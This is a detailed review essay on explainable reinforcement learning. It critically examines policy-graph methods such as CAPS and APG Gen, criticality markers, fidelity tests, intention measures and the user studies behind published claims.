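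For agents that sample their actions from a probability distribution, CAPS treats low policy entropy as the sign of a critical state. With three actions, entropy ranges from 0, when the agent is certain to pick one action, to about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. Probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give about 0.39. CAPS averages the entropy over the recorded states in each node and highlights the 10% of nodes with the lowest averages.

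For agents that always choose the same action in a given state, CAPS replaces entropy with the gap between the highest and lowest action values. A critical state has low entropy but a large gap, so the cut-off must be reversed. McCalmon and colleagues call the gap a "proxy" for entropy and do not mention this reversal. Using the gap in the published rule unchanged would highlight the least critical nodes, though their software may handle this correctly.

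McCalmone and colleagues credit the gap to Huang and colleagues, whose own formula subtracts the average action value from the highest one. The difference matters when a single action is absurd. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road, where a sudden turn of the wheel could send it into a wall. With five steering actions and invented values, the two formulas give:

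| Situation | Action values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, one action hits a wall | −10 four times, −100 once | 90 | 18 |
| Emergency, only one action avoids a crash | −10 once, −100 four times | 90 | 72 |

The CAPS formula cannot distinguish the empty road from the emergency. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* suggests giving more weight to plausible actions, which would widen the difference.

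### Certainty and importance

An agent can be certain about a choice that does not matter. The self-driving car described earlier follows a road sign at a junction with two equally long routes, so its policy has an entropy of 0 there. But both turns lead to the same reward, so the gap between their action values is also 0.

Huang and colleagues warn that ordinary training can produce agents that are almost certain of their action in every state, which makes every state look critical. They therefore trained their agents with an extra reward for randomness, which encourages an agent to vary its actions wherever doing so loses little reward. Even then, they found action values more reliable than entropy, because an agent can appear random in ways that don't affect what it does. McCalmone and colleagues trained their stochastic agents with PPO, a standard algorithm, but do not report whether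 they included a reward for randomness. Without one, low entropy is weak evidence that a node matters.

An agent can also be undecided when a lot is at stake. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. In 294 states from 70 tasks, they varied the agent's next action and measured how much the final reward changed. The choice of action had almost no effect in over half the states and a large effect in about 10%. The states with a large effect had higher entropy, the opposite of the pattern CAPS relies on.

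The definitions explain part of this disagreement. Shen and colleagues draw the alternative actions from the agent's own policy, so a state where the agent always does the same thing counts as unimportant. Huang and colleagues consider how bad the other actions would be, even if the agent would never take them. A supervisor needs to know about states where an unusual action would be disastrous, and also about states where the agent's policy is split between actions and the choice matters.

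In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) tested quick markers against a direct measurement of true criticality, which they define as the expected loss of reward when random actions replace the agent's choices for a set number of steps. For one type of agent, the marker was the gap in action values that CAPS uses, and for the other it was the gap between the largest and smallest log probabilities of the actions.

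They call the relationship between the marker and true criticality noisy and weak. In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, many moments with the highest marker values had a true criticality of about 0 for up to four random actions. In Pong, the marker underestimated the importance of some situations.

A rough marker can still help direct a supervisor's attention. Grushin and colleagues used their measurements to convert marker values into safety margins, which estimate how many random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. For one Beamrider agent, 47% of losses occurred in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. CAPS has no such calibration, so its red outlines do not show how much reward is at stake.

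### Always a tenth of the nodes

The cut-off in CAPS is relative, so a graph with ten nodes will normally have one critical node, shown in red, however many dangerous situations the task contains. Even an agent that acts almost at random everywhere gets a critical node, which marks the group of states where its actions are slightly less random.

The Cartpole graph may show the opposite problem. McCalmone and colleagues describe several nodes in which the pole is falling to the left or right and the agent keeps taking the same action until the pole is stable again. CAPS marks only one of them as critical. The task is symmetrical, so a fall to one side should be about as serious as a fall to the other.

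Averaging over a node can also hide a critical state. If 38 states have an entropy of 1.0 and two have an entropy of 0, the node's average is 0.95, and CAPS would probably leave it unmarked. Huang and colleagues instead picked the most critical 10% of states from 10,000 time steps first, then grouped those into ten clusters and showed people the most critical state from each. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) also uses a 10% cut-off, but applies it to individual states. It scores each state by how much choosing an action reduces the uncertainty about future reward.

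Huang and colleagues intended critical states as a test of the agent. If a self-driving car treats an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, or does not treat a red light as critical, it has probably learned the task incorrectly. In one of their studies, 60 people judged two driving agents, one of which failed in several simple traffic situations. People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse agent, but people who had watched a one-minute run or seen random states were not.

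The second half of this test works poorly with CAPS. If only one node in ten can be red, the red-light node may be unmarked just because it ranked second. Printing the average entropy on every node would solve this. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) similarly plots how strongly an agent prefers one action over the others across 1,000 runs instead of setting a cut-off.

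### Forcing a different action

A red node shows that the agent is sure of its action, but not what would happen if it did something else. Liu and colleagues added a way to find out:

1. Choose a critical node and note the agent's usual action there.
2. Force the agent to take a different action.
3. Let the agent follow its normal policy from then on.
4. Report the number of steps to completion and the probability of failure.

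In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, the number of steps after a forced action directly measures that action's value, apart from the sign and any discounting. The rollouts can therefore check whether the nodes outlined in red are critical. If every alternative in such a node adds only a step or two, the choice there matters little. But Liu and colleagues force actions only in nodes that CAPS has marked, so their procedure cannot find important nodes that CAPS missed. Running it on every node would be a better test.

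One forced action may also be too small a change. A single push barely alters the car's velocity, and the agent can start correcting it on the next step. Grushin and colleagues tried between one and 32 random actions in a row. In Beamrider, one random action usually had little effect, but 16 usually hurt performance, even at moments with low marker values.

The method also needs a simulator that can start from a chosen state. This is easy in Mountain Car, where setting the car's position and velocity is enough, but much harder for a physical robot.

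### The failure predictor

Liu and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the probability of failure. It has two layers of 64 units and learns from about 100,000 samples, each pairing a state with the probability that the agent fails within a set number of steps. CAPS then averages the network's predictions over the recorded states in a node.

This takes 100,000 samples, at least 200 times as much data as the graph itself, which uses fewer than 500 time steps. At up to 200 steps per run, that is at least 500 runs of Mountain Car, compared with three in the example command from McCalmone and colleagues. Only the graph itself, therefore, has the advantage of needing a small sample. Someone who collects the larger sample could also use it to improve the probabilities on the arrows.

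A good agent rarely fails, so estimating its failure rate takes more data. If three runs pass through a node without failing, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With 500 such runs, the upper limit falls to 0.6%.

The source of the samples matters as well as their number. Liu and colleagues build on a method that looks for states where the agent performs badly, but they also write that the data can come from observing the agent in normal operation. If the agent never failed in those observations, the network would learn to predict a failure probability near 0 everywhere, including in the unfamiliar states that a forced action can lead to. What-if questions are about those states. Counting failures in the forced rollouts would avoid this problem.

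### Forty-seven steps and no failures

The node "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly" shows 47 remaining steps and a 0% probability of failure. Both figures are for an agent that follows its normal policy, which in this state is to coast. To answer a what-if question, the reader also needs the same figures for another action. If forcing a push to the left led to 60 remaining steps, for example, that push would add 13 steps.

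The 47 is also an average. Every state in the node could be about 47 steps from the flag, or nine states out of ten could need 42 steps and the tenth 92, because from there the car has to swing back and forth once more. Similarly, an average failure probability of 5% could mean a small risk in every state or certain failure in one state out of twenty. Showing the value for the worst state next to the average would distinguish these cases.

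A node is a group of states, but a forced rollout has to start from one particular state. Liu and colleagues do not specify how they choose that state. If a node mixes several situations, the answer to a what-if question could depend on the choice.

With a deterministic simulator and a fixed policy, comparing the two rollouts shows exactly what the forced action changed from that state. The comparison does not explain why the agent prefers its usual action or establish that the alternative is bad in itself. The agent may do poorly after a forced push because it rarely encountered the resulting states in training, while another agent might recover easily.

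### When luck decides the outcome

Liu and colleagues say their failure figures are hard to interpret in Blackjack. The player draws cards to get as close to 21 as possible without going over, and can lose even after making the best choice. Every node therefore has some probability of failure, and a figure of 40% could be due to a poor decision or simply to unlucky cards.

A single forced rollout is weak evidence here. Drawing another card with a hand of 20 is a terrible move unless the player holds an ace that can count as 11, but one time in 13 the card is an ace and the player reaches 21. The reader needs failure rates for both actions over many games. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 40% and 45% would take about 1,500 rollouts per action.

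The number of steps doesn't help either, because the final node, "End of Game", covers both wins and losses. A player who goes over 21 on the first card finishes quickly, so a low number of steps can mean a loss.

The nodes also combine hands with very different risks. In one of them, the player has up to 16 points and always draws. Drawing a card at 11 points can't take the player over 21, but at 16 points with no ace, eight of the 13 card ranks do, a 62% chance of losing immediately. A single failure rate for the whole node hides this difference, even if it comes from thousands of games.

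## Testing whether the graph predicts the agent

A policy graph predicts what the agent does in each node and where that action leads. Published tests mostly check only the first prediction. A full evaluation would use five tests, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Predict the agent's action in the states used to build the graph.
2. Predict its action in states from new runs.
3. Predict which node it reaches next.
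4. Predict its actions several steps ahead.
5. Let a second agent act from the graph and compare its reward with the original agent's.

### A perfect score with wrong arrows

APG Gen passes the weakest test by design, because it starts by grouping the recorded states by action. For a deterministic policy, the graph scores 100% even if its arrows are wrong, like the 50/50 arrows in the merged factory graph.

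As with CAPS, a fair test on new runs assigns each state to a node without using the action the agent takes there. APG Gen's splitting rules start from that action, so they can't be used here. A program can instead assign each new state to the node that contains the most similar recorded state. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) measure similarity by counting the predicates on which two states differ, and the same count works for binary features.

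An invented example shows what the tests of the arrows add. A robot waits three steps for a machine to finish, collects the part and starts again. Its graph has one node for waiting and one for collecting. Two-thirds of the records in the waiting node stay there and one-third lead to collecting. The table gives the average probability that the graph assigns to what the robot really does, next to a guess that always gives waiting 75% and collecting 25%:

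| Prediction | Graph | Guess from overall frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | 100% | 62.5% |
| One step ahead | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| Two steps ahead | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Three steps ahead | 63.0% | 62.5% |

The graph predicts the robot's current action perfectly but is almost useless for predicting anything later, because it does not record how long the robot has already waited.

A second robot that acted from this graph would still earn the full reward, because it would only look up the action for its current node and never use the arrows. Comparing rewards is a demanding test of the actions, since it weights each mistake by how much reward it loses, but the arrows need separate tests.

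### Different ways to count fidelity

McCalmone and colleagues measure fidelity over the agent's steps, so common situations dominate the score. *ReShap* (2026), which replaces a trained policy with an interpretable one, instead measures the share of states in which the two policies choose the same action. If each state counts once, a rare state affects the score as much as a common one.

When a node has several actions, the tester can predict the most common one every time or draw one at random in proportion to how often each occurs there. McCalmone and colleagues do not specify which they did.

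These choices can reverse a comparison between two graphs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an agent at a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent goes left on yellow, up on green, and left, down or right with equal probability on red. Going up earns a reward on green and a penalty on red, and nothing else affects the reward. One graph gives green its own node and merges red with yellow. The other gives red its own node and merges yellow with green. Their description implies these scores:

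| Measure | Green separate | Red separate |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity per step, most common action | 70% | 65% |
| Fidelity per step, action drawn at random | 54% | 61% |
| Fidelity per state, most common action | 78% | 44% |
| Share of the reward earned, action drawn at random | 100% | 9% |

Only the graph with a separate green node captures the decision that earns the reward, but the other graph scores better on one of the three versions of fidelity.

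Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the example to criticise average action entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent's action is at each node, on average. Lower entropy is better, and they report 0.71 for the graph with a separate red node and 0.89 for the graph without one. The frequencies above give 0.95 and 1.15 bits, but the ranking is the same.

A fidelity score also needs a lower and an upper reference point. If an agent pushes right in 80% of its steps, a graph with a single node scores 80% by always predicting that action, so a score of 75% would be poor. If an agent chooses among three actions with equal probability in every state, no graph can be expected to score above 33%.

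### Results for APG Gen

Topin and Veloso tested APG Gen on randomly generated PrereqWorld factory problems. Each point in their charts of prediction accuracy combines the results of 1,000 evaluations on each of 100 problems. Each problem had 15 items and therefore 32,768 states, half of them non-terminal.

In one test, Topin and Veloso checked whether APG Gen could identify the features that matter in a given state. They built graphs from only some of the non-terminal states and compared each feature's classification, important or unimportant, with a ground truth computed for that problem. With 10% of the states, about 1,600, more than 93% of the classifications were correct. With 80% of the states, 98.7% were correct, with or without randomness.

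These percentages measure accuracy on single features, and each state has 15. If errors were independent, all 15 classifications would be right in about 34% of states at 93% accuracy, and in about 82% at 98.7% accuracy. Also, if only three of the 15 features mattered in a typical state, calling every feature unimportant would score 80%. The results show that APG Gen can generalise from a small sample, but a supervisor can't expect a complete and correct list of important features for every state.

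The other accuracy test covered actions several steps ahead. Topin and Veloso built each graph from half as many records as there were non-terminal states, then compared its predicted probability of each action *n* steps later with the true probability. Without randomness, the predictions were consistently correct. In two versions with randomness, accuracy fell steadily as *n* increased.

The perfect result is surprising because the published splitting rule produces the merged factory graph, which mispredicts later actions even without randomness. The paper's software may split groups more finely than the pseudocode does, or such close cases may be rare in larger problems. The first explanation would fit the paper's eight-item graph, in which every arrow has probability 1.

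Topin and Veloso take the lack of a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that the Markov assumption is reasonable. Comparing the graph's predictions with a guess based on overall action frequencies would be better evidence. In the waiting robot's graph, accuracy also changes little after the first step, but by then the graph predicts no better than that guess.

Topin and Veloso also measured the size of the graphs for problems with five to 30 items, or 32 to 1,073,741,824 states. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. They suggest that the size depends mainly on how many actions the agent needs to finish. Their problem generator kept the number of actions close to twice the number of items, so it rose only from about 10 to about 60. A task in which extra states require different behaviour could need a much larger graph. They tested accuracy only at 15 items, so they did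 not show that the small graphs for the largest problems predict well.

The tests show how APG Gen performs with exact values and a suitable vocabulary, because the policies came from value iteration rather than neural networks and the states already consisted of binary features. A learned agent may behave inconsistently in similar states.

### Results for CAPS

McCalmone and colleagues compared the fidelity of CAPS with that of APG Gen and Zahavy and colleagues' method in five environments. They ran the agent for about 2,000 steps in each environment and averaged the results over ten graphs per method. CAPS was comparable or better in every environment except one grid world, where APG Gen did better. They present the results in charts, with no percentages or margin for "comparable" in the text.

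The agents in this comparison used PPO and had stochastic policies, which APG Gen does not support. McCalmone and colleagues do not explain how they adapted APG Gen to these agents. They attribute its success in the grid world to a policy that was "deterministic enough" for APG Gen to memorise state-action pairs. This suggests that the other environments put APG Gen at a disadvantage. A comparison on deterministic agents would be fairer, but their separate test with DQN agents covered only CAPS.

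The grid world is also an easy test for APG Gen. McCalmone and colleagues describe an agent that moves up from the start, right along the edge of a cliff and down to the goal. On the standard 4 by 12 grid this takes 13 steps, so 2,000 steps would repeat the same route about 150 times, and memorising 13 actions would give a perfect score. In Mountain Car, 2,000 steps could come from as few as ten runs, which would limit the variety of situations tested.

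CAPS had similar fidelity for PPO and DQN agents, and McCalmon and colleagues conclude that it is "invariant to the agent's learning algorithm". They tested only two algorithms in five small environments, which supports the weaker claim that CAPS can handle both kinds of policy.

The two versions of the paper disagree about which environments they tested:

| | 2022 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
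| In both lists | Blackjack, Cliffworld, Mountain Car | Blackjack, Cliffworld, Mountain Car |
| In one list only | Cartpole, Lunar Lander | Gridworld, Taxi |
| Environment where APG Gen did better | "Gridworld" | "Cliffworld" |

The 2022 paper calls Cliffworld a standard grid world, so both names for the exception may refer to the same task. Liu and colleagues otherwise describe the results in almost the same words as before, although two of the five environments have changed. The change also affects what the results cover, because three of the 2022 environments have continuous states and only one of the 2023 environments does.

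### Acting from the graph

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues ran the reward test in Overcooked-AI, a game where two agents share a kitchen and deliver onion soup. They built graphs from predicates, using 1,500 runs of up to 400 steps each. A second agent then took over and chose its actions at random, with each action's probability equal to its share in the agent's current node.

In one layout, the agents stand in separate areas and one must pass ingredients to the other over a counter. A pair containing an agent trained to work with a human-like partner earned 107.99 on average. Replacing that agent with one that acted from the graph gave these results:

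| Predicates in the graph | Action entropy | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 1.70 | −107.99 |
| Basic set and what the partner holds | 1.57 | −107.99 |
| Basic set and the partner's direction | 1.65 | +0.61 |
| All of these | 1.49 | +8.61 |

The first two graphs lost the entire reward. Including what the partner holds gave a lower entropy than including the partner's direction, but only the direction restored the reward. A measure of how clearly the nodes predict actions would have favoured the wrong graph of the two. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make losses positive, but the results make sense only with losses negative.)

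A policy built from the graph can earn the same reward as the agent while choosing different actions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that if it earns more than the agent, the graph may have captured a different policy. The reward test therefore works best alongside a comparison of the actions.

### Measuring how much behaviour has a purpose

The same paper examines how often a graph can be used to explain an action by what the action leads to. The user first lists possible goals, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call desires. Each desire combines a set of states with an action that achieves the goal in those states, such as "interact" when the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter.

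The intention for a desire *d* in state *s* is a probability calculated from the graph:

I_d(s) = probability that the agent, starting in s, eventually achieves d

A program works backwards from the states where the agent can achieve the desire, multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding the results. "Intention" refers only to this total probability. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Policy Graphs and Intention* that some agents may have no explicit intentions.

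The user then chooses a commitment threshold, C, and ignores any intention below it. Two measures follow:

- Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in states where at least one intention reaches C.
- Reliability is the average intention in those states, weighted by how often the agent visits them.

Suppose an agent spends 50% of its time in states with an intention of 0.9, 30% in states with 0.6 and 20% in states with 0.2. At a threshold of C = 0.5, interpretability is 80% and reliability is about 79%. Raising C to 0.8 lowers interpretability to 50% and raises reliability to 90%. The user can therefore set the threshold to explain more of the behaviour or to be right more often.

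Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested three desires: serving soup, starting to cook in an empty pot, and adding an onion to a pot that already has one. At C = 0.5, one PPO agent in the layout with separate areas had an interpretability of 77% and a reliability of 91%. In a simpler layout, interpretability was about 15% for the agents that specialised in delivering soup, because they seemed idle most of the time. Low interpretability can also mean that the list of desires is incomplete. In the layout with separate areas, two agents could not reach a pot or the serving counter, so none of the three desires could apply to them.

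Reliability is calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so it doesn't independently test the graph. If the arrows are misleading over several steps, the intentions will be too. Reliability also can't fall below the threshold C, because it averages only intentions that reach C. The formula sets no time limit, and even an agent that acted at random had high reliability in the few states where it would eventually achieve a desire by chance. Counting how often the agent achieves the desire within a fixed number of steps in new runs would provide an independent check.

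The group has since applied the method to driving in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025), using 830 recorded trips of about 20 seconds each, described by eleven predicates. The desires they defined included unsafe behaviour, such as failing to brake for pedestrians, so a high intention to fulfil one of these could be a warning. The map data did not include traffic light colours, and they assumed every light was red. A car that correctly drives through a green light therefore counts as not fulfilling the desire to stop. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese plans to extend this work to agents that pursue several goals and prioritise among them.

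### Transitions that nobody has observed

Even a large sample can miss important behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built a graph of one Overcooked agent from 1,500 runs, then followed the agent through a new one. Late in the new run, the agent stood by the serving counter holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. The graph did not include this situation, and the agent kept turning and interacting with the onion instead of serving the soup.

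*StructRL* (Nowak, 2026) builds a graph from an agent's experience during training and uses it to plan routes to a goal. It treats missing edges as "unsupported, not impossible", and the planner makes no decision in states without an observed path to the goal. The same caution applies to policy graphs. McCalmone and colleagues' Cartpole graph, for example, has no node for a fallen pole, and they conclude only that the agent did not fail during the recorded steps.

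As with failure rates, a transition that never appears in the records may still be possible, and the number of records determines how probable it could be. If 50 independent records contain no transition to "crash", the true probability could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Records from the same run are often similar, so the real uncertainty is usually greater than this.

Nowak distinguishes missing data from bad grouping, which needs a different remedy. For each combination of node and action, the program finds the most frequent next node and calculates the share of records that lead there. The average of these shares is the transition consistency. It quantifies the earlier check for several arrows out of one node. As with that check, a poor result suggests bad grouping only if the environment has no randomness.

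In PointMaze, a task in which an agent pushes a ball through a maze, Nowak grouped states by the ball's position on a grid and measured a transition consistency of 0.59. More records would make the graph's arrows more accurate averages but would not separate the merged states. Even a consistency of 1 would not prove that the grouping is good, because unobserved transitions could still differ.

### A short test routine

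Someone who receives a policy graph can check it in five steps:

1. Record new runs with the finished policy from varied starting points. Keep whole runs out of the graph, because neighbouring steps in one run can be almost identical.
2. Place each new state using its features alone. Report the share of steps with no suitable node separately from the share of wrong predictions.
3. Score the current action, the next node and the actions two, five and ten steps ahead. Compare each score with a guess from overall frequencies.
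4. Repeat the scoring for each node, since a good average can hide a rare node where mistakes are expensive.
5. If a simulator is available, let a second agent act from the graph and compare average rewards over many runs.

If many states have no suitable node, the graph needs more records. If it predicts current actions well but later ones badly, it probably needs finer groups. If its predicted actions usually match the agent's but the second agent receives much less reward, the mistakes are in the states that affect reward most, which are the ones to inspect first.

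## What the user studies measured

A graph that closely matches an agent's actions is still useless to someone who cannot read it. Two studies tested CAPS with people who were not experts in reinforcement learning. The first measured whether people could find a car's situation in the graph and name the agent's next action. The second focused on how confident people felt after asking what-if questions.

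Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that only 16 of the 74 papers in a later version of Milani and colleagues' survey included a user study.

### Three pictures of a car

McCalmone and colleagues recruited English speakers in North America through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had strong records on the site. Each worker saw a description of Mountain Car and a still frame from a run. Some saw no graph, and the others each saw one graph made by CAPS, APG Gen, or Zahavy and colleagues' method.

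The researchers picked three frames by hand from a single run, with the car on the left slope, at the bottom and on the right slope. They asked the people with a graph two questions:

1. Which node represents the car's current situation?
2. Which action will the agent probably take next?

Workers with a graph saw the correct node before the second question. Those without a graph answered only the second question. A timer kept workers on the first question for at least 60 seconds and on the second for at least 30. Each correct answer raised the payment by 50%.

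The results for all responses were:

| Graph shown | Answers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | 37 s |
| APG Gen | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 130 s |
| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 115 s |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 114 s |

CAPS did best by a wide margin. For both questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81% for CAPS and 8% to 29% for Zahavy and colleagues' method, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

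The number of participants is uncertain. The 2022 paper reports 120 workers, but the answers in its table add up to 163, which is the number of workers Liu and colleagues report in the 2023 version. Perhaps some of the 120 answered for more than one frame. If so, the answers are not all independent and the true intervals are somewhat wider, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

### Where "80% against 10%" comes from

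The abstracts of both papers state that people interpreted the agent correctly 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% with the next best method. These figures cover only the 20 slowest responses for each method. The share of people who answered both questions correctly depends on how many responses count:

| Responses counted | CAPS | Zahavy and colleagues' method | APG Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 slowest | 80% | 10% | 5% |
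| 30 slowest | 70% | 13% | 3% |
| All | 70% | 16% | 3% |

CAPS leads in every row, and counting only the slowest responses widens its lead from 54 to 70 percentage points. The results table in the 2023 paper lists only the figures for all responses, but the abstract and conclusion give 80% and 10%, which are the figures for the slowest responses.

McCalmone and colleagues write that people who took longer gave better answers, except with the APG Gen graph. Their figures for the second question show nearly the opposite for the two rival graphs. With APG Gen, 40% of the 20 slowest responses named the right action, compared with 28% of all responses. With Zahavy and colleagues' method, 45% of the 20 slowest responses did, compared with 47% of all responses.

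A slow response can come from careful thought, confusion or an interruption. In their own experiment, Towers and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.325 between a person's total time and accuracy, so time accounted for about 11% of the variation in accuracy. Attention checks would be a better way to remove careless answers, provided the researchers set the exclusion rule before they see the results.

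### Worse than guessing

Only one of the 33 people without a graph named the correct action. Random guessing among three actions would give about 11 correct answers, and the chance of it giving one or none is about 1 in 37,000, so these people were not guessing at random. Most of them probably expected the car to push right, towards the flag.

McCalmone and colleagues chose Mountain Car because a trained agent's actions there can seem wrong to a layperson, which makes it a sensible test of whether a graph can correct a mistaken intuition. But the 3% measures how misleading these three frames are, not how little people know about the agent generally. Suppose the agent pushes right in half of all its steps. On frames drawn at random, a person who always answered "push right" would score 50% without a graph. The graph could then add at most 50 percentage points, compared with the 84 it added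 here.

Three frames are also a very small sample of the car's situations. The reported p-values, all below 0.01, show that other people would probably get similar results with the same frames, but not whether the results would hold for different frames.

The still frames also do not show which way the car is moving or how fast, although the CAPS labels depend on both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this omission and plan to add short video clips. Another problem is that the agent alternates between all three actions at the bottom of the valley, so the "correct" action there can only be the most likely one. A person who chose another action might still have matched the agent's real next move.

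### Better groups or better labels?

The three graphs differed in how they labelled their nodes as well as in how they grouped the states. Nodes in the CAPS graph had labels in words, nodes in Zahavy and colleagues' graph had pictures, and nodes in the APG Gen graph had neither. Accuracy on the first question fell in the same order, from 78% to 42% to 3%.

Without a label or picture, a reader has almost no way to tell which node stands for the left slope, however well the method grouped the states. APG Gen can describe its nodes by their binary features, so printing those descriptions would have made the comparison fairer. So would applying the CAPS labelling method to all three graphs. The study shows that a labelled graph is easier to use than the other two, but not that CAPS forms better groups.

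Topin and Veloso wrote in 2019 that they were conducting a user study of APG Gen's explanations "in different presentation formats", but it does not appear to have been published. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the evaluation of Topin and Veloso's graph as computational, based on how the graph's size grows. The Mountain Car study, run by the developers of a competing method, therefore seems to be the only published test of an APG Gen graph on people.

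### Reading an action or predicting one

The second question should depend less on labels, since everyone knew the correct node by then. The published percentages make it possible to work out how people did on this question according to whether they had found the node themselves:

| Graph | Correct action, found the node | Correct action, told the node |
|---|---|---|
| APG Gen | 1 of 1 | 10 of 38 (26%) |
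| Zahavy and colleagues' method | 7 of 19 (37%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| CAPS | 32 of 36 (89%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

McCalmon and colleagues emphasise the 89% and conclude that people can easily predict the action once they have found the right node. But people who had chosen the wrong node did nearly as well after learning which node was right, so with CAPS the second question mainly tests whether someone can read an action off an arrow in the graph.

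That is still worth testing, because a supervisor has to be able to read the graph, and most people failed with the other two. The APG Gen result is especially odd. If the study's graph printed the action beside each node, as Topin and Veloso's drawing does, people who knew the node only had to copy the action, yet 28% is no better than guessing among three. Many participants may not have understood the notation, and a short tutorial might have changed the result.

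Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, identify two weaknesses of next-action questions. The test works properly only if the explanation does not already contain the next action, and a policy graph always does. An agent may also take hundreds of actions to reach its goal, so knowing the next one gives little information about its overall plan. The method is still used in *ReShap*, published in November 2026, where people use an interpretable policy to work out the agent's action in selected states.

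Neither question in the first CAPS study covered what happens after the next action, so a participant could answer both correctly without realising that the car must first swing left.

McCalmon and colleagues also tested CAPS graphs of different sizes. The size chosen by their formula gave the best combination of reader accuracy and low cluster-policy entropy. Because the same method produced all of these graphs, this comparison comes closer to testing the grouping itself. However, it covers only one environment, and changing the groups also changes their labels.

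### Confidence after asking "what if"

For the second study, Liu and colleagues sent their what-if tool to students from different disciplines at Wake Forest University. About three-quarters of them reported no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. The text gives 50 students, while the tables list 51 for Gridworld and 44 for Mountain Car. In each environment, the students went through four stages:

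1. They read a description of the environment and rated their confidence in understanding it.
2. They used the CAPS graph to say how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was to fail from the start, and what it would do in a particular node.
3. They asked up to three what-if questions and judged whether the agent's behaviour in each scenario was optimal.
4. They rated their confidence in understanding the agent's behaviour.

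The changes in confidence were:

| | Gridworld | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 15 (29.4%) | 21 (47.7%) |
| Stayed the same | 26 (51.0%) | 15 (34.1%) |
| Fell | 10 (19.6%) | 8 (18.2%) |

The paper's text gives the Gridworld increase as 20.4%, but the table gives 29.4%, which is the correct figure for 15 out of 51. A sign test, which checks whether rises outnumber falls by more than chance would explain, gives a p-value of about 0.42 for Gridworld and 0.02 for Mountain Car. So only the Mountain Car result is reasonably strong evidence that confidence tended to rise.

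Liu and colleagues make a larger claim in the abstract, that confidence increased for 68.2% of users. In Mountain Car that would be 30 of the 44 students, but the table shows 21. The other nine may have started and finished at the highest confidence level. The averages in the paper are consistent with this, and counting the same way would give 72.5% for Gridworld, which would fit the introduction's "at least 68.2%". Liu and colleagues do not explain the figure. If they counted this way, the 68.2% includes students whose confidence stayed the same.

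A similar problem affects their statement that the explanations failed to improve the confidence of only 8% of the Gridworld students. That figure includes the four students whose confidence stayed at a level below the top, but not the ten whose confidence fell.

### What could have changed the ratings

The study had no control group, so we cannot tell from the ratings how much the what-if questions contributed. Students might have become more confident just by spending longer with the task or by seeing the graph. The two ratings also measured different things. A student could understand the rules of Gridworld perfectly from the start and still be unsure how the agent behaves.

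The scale runs from 0 to 3, which also limits how ratings could change. In Gridworld, 31 of the 51 students started at 3, so their ratings couldn't rise, and the ratings of students who started at 0 couldn't fall. Even if ratings varied at random, the least confident students would tend to gain the most.

Among students who started below the top confidence level, confidence rose for 75% in both Mountain Car (21 of 28) and Gridworld (15 of 20). Liu and colleagues conclude that their tool is more effective in environments that are harder to understand, because confidence rose for more students in Mountain Car. However, more students there started below the top level and so could report a rise.

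The questions about the graph gave more objective results:

| Question | Correct in Gridworld | Correct in Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to finish | 60.8% | 79.5% |
| Probability of failure at the start | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Action in a particular node | 96.1% | 97.7% |

These scores show that most students could find information in a CAPS graph, but they don't cover the what-if questions, which came afterwards. Liu and colleagues write that the explanations increased accuracy in Mountain Car "by 95%", but they did not measure accuracy without the graph, so they could not calculate an increase. They suspect that many Gridworld students got the number of steps wrong because they counted squares in the picture instead of using the graph.

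Students whose confidence rose did better on the question about steps. In Gridworld, 80% of them answered correctly, compared with 40% of those whose confidence fell. This suggests that confidence and understanding were related. But the groups were small, and in Mountain Car the students whose confidence fell (75% correct) did better than those whose confidence did not change (60%).

### Confidence is a poor measure of understanding

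Towers and colleagues tested this relationship directly. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Afterwards, people rated how well each type of explanation had helped them understand the goal:

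| Type of explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
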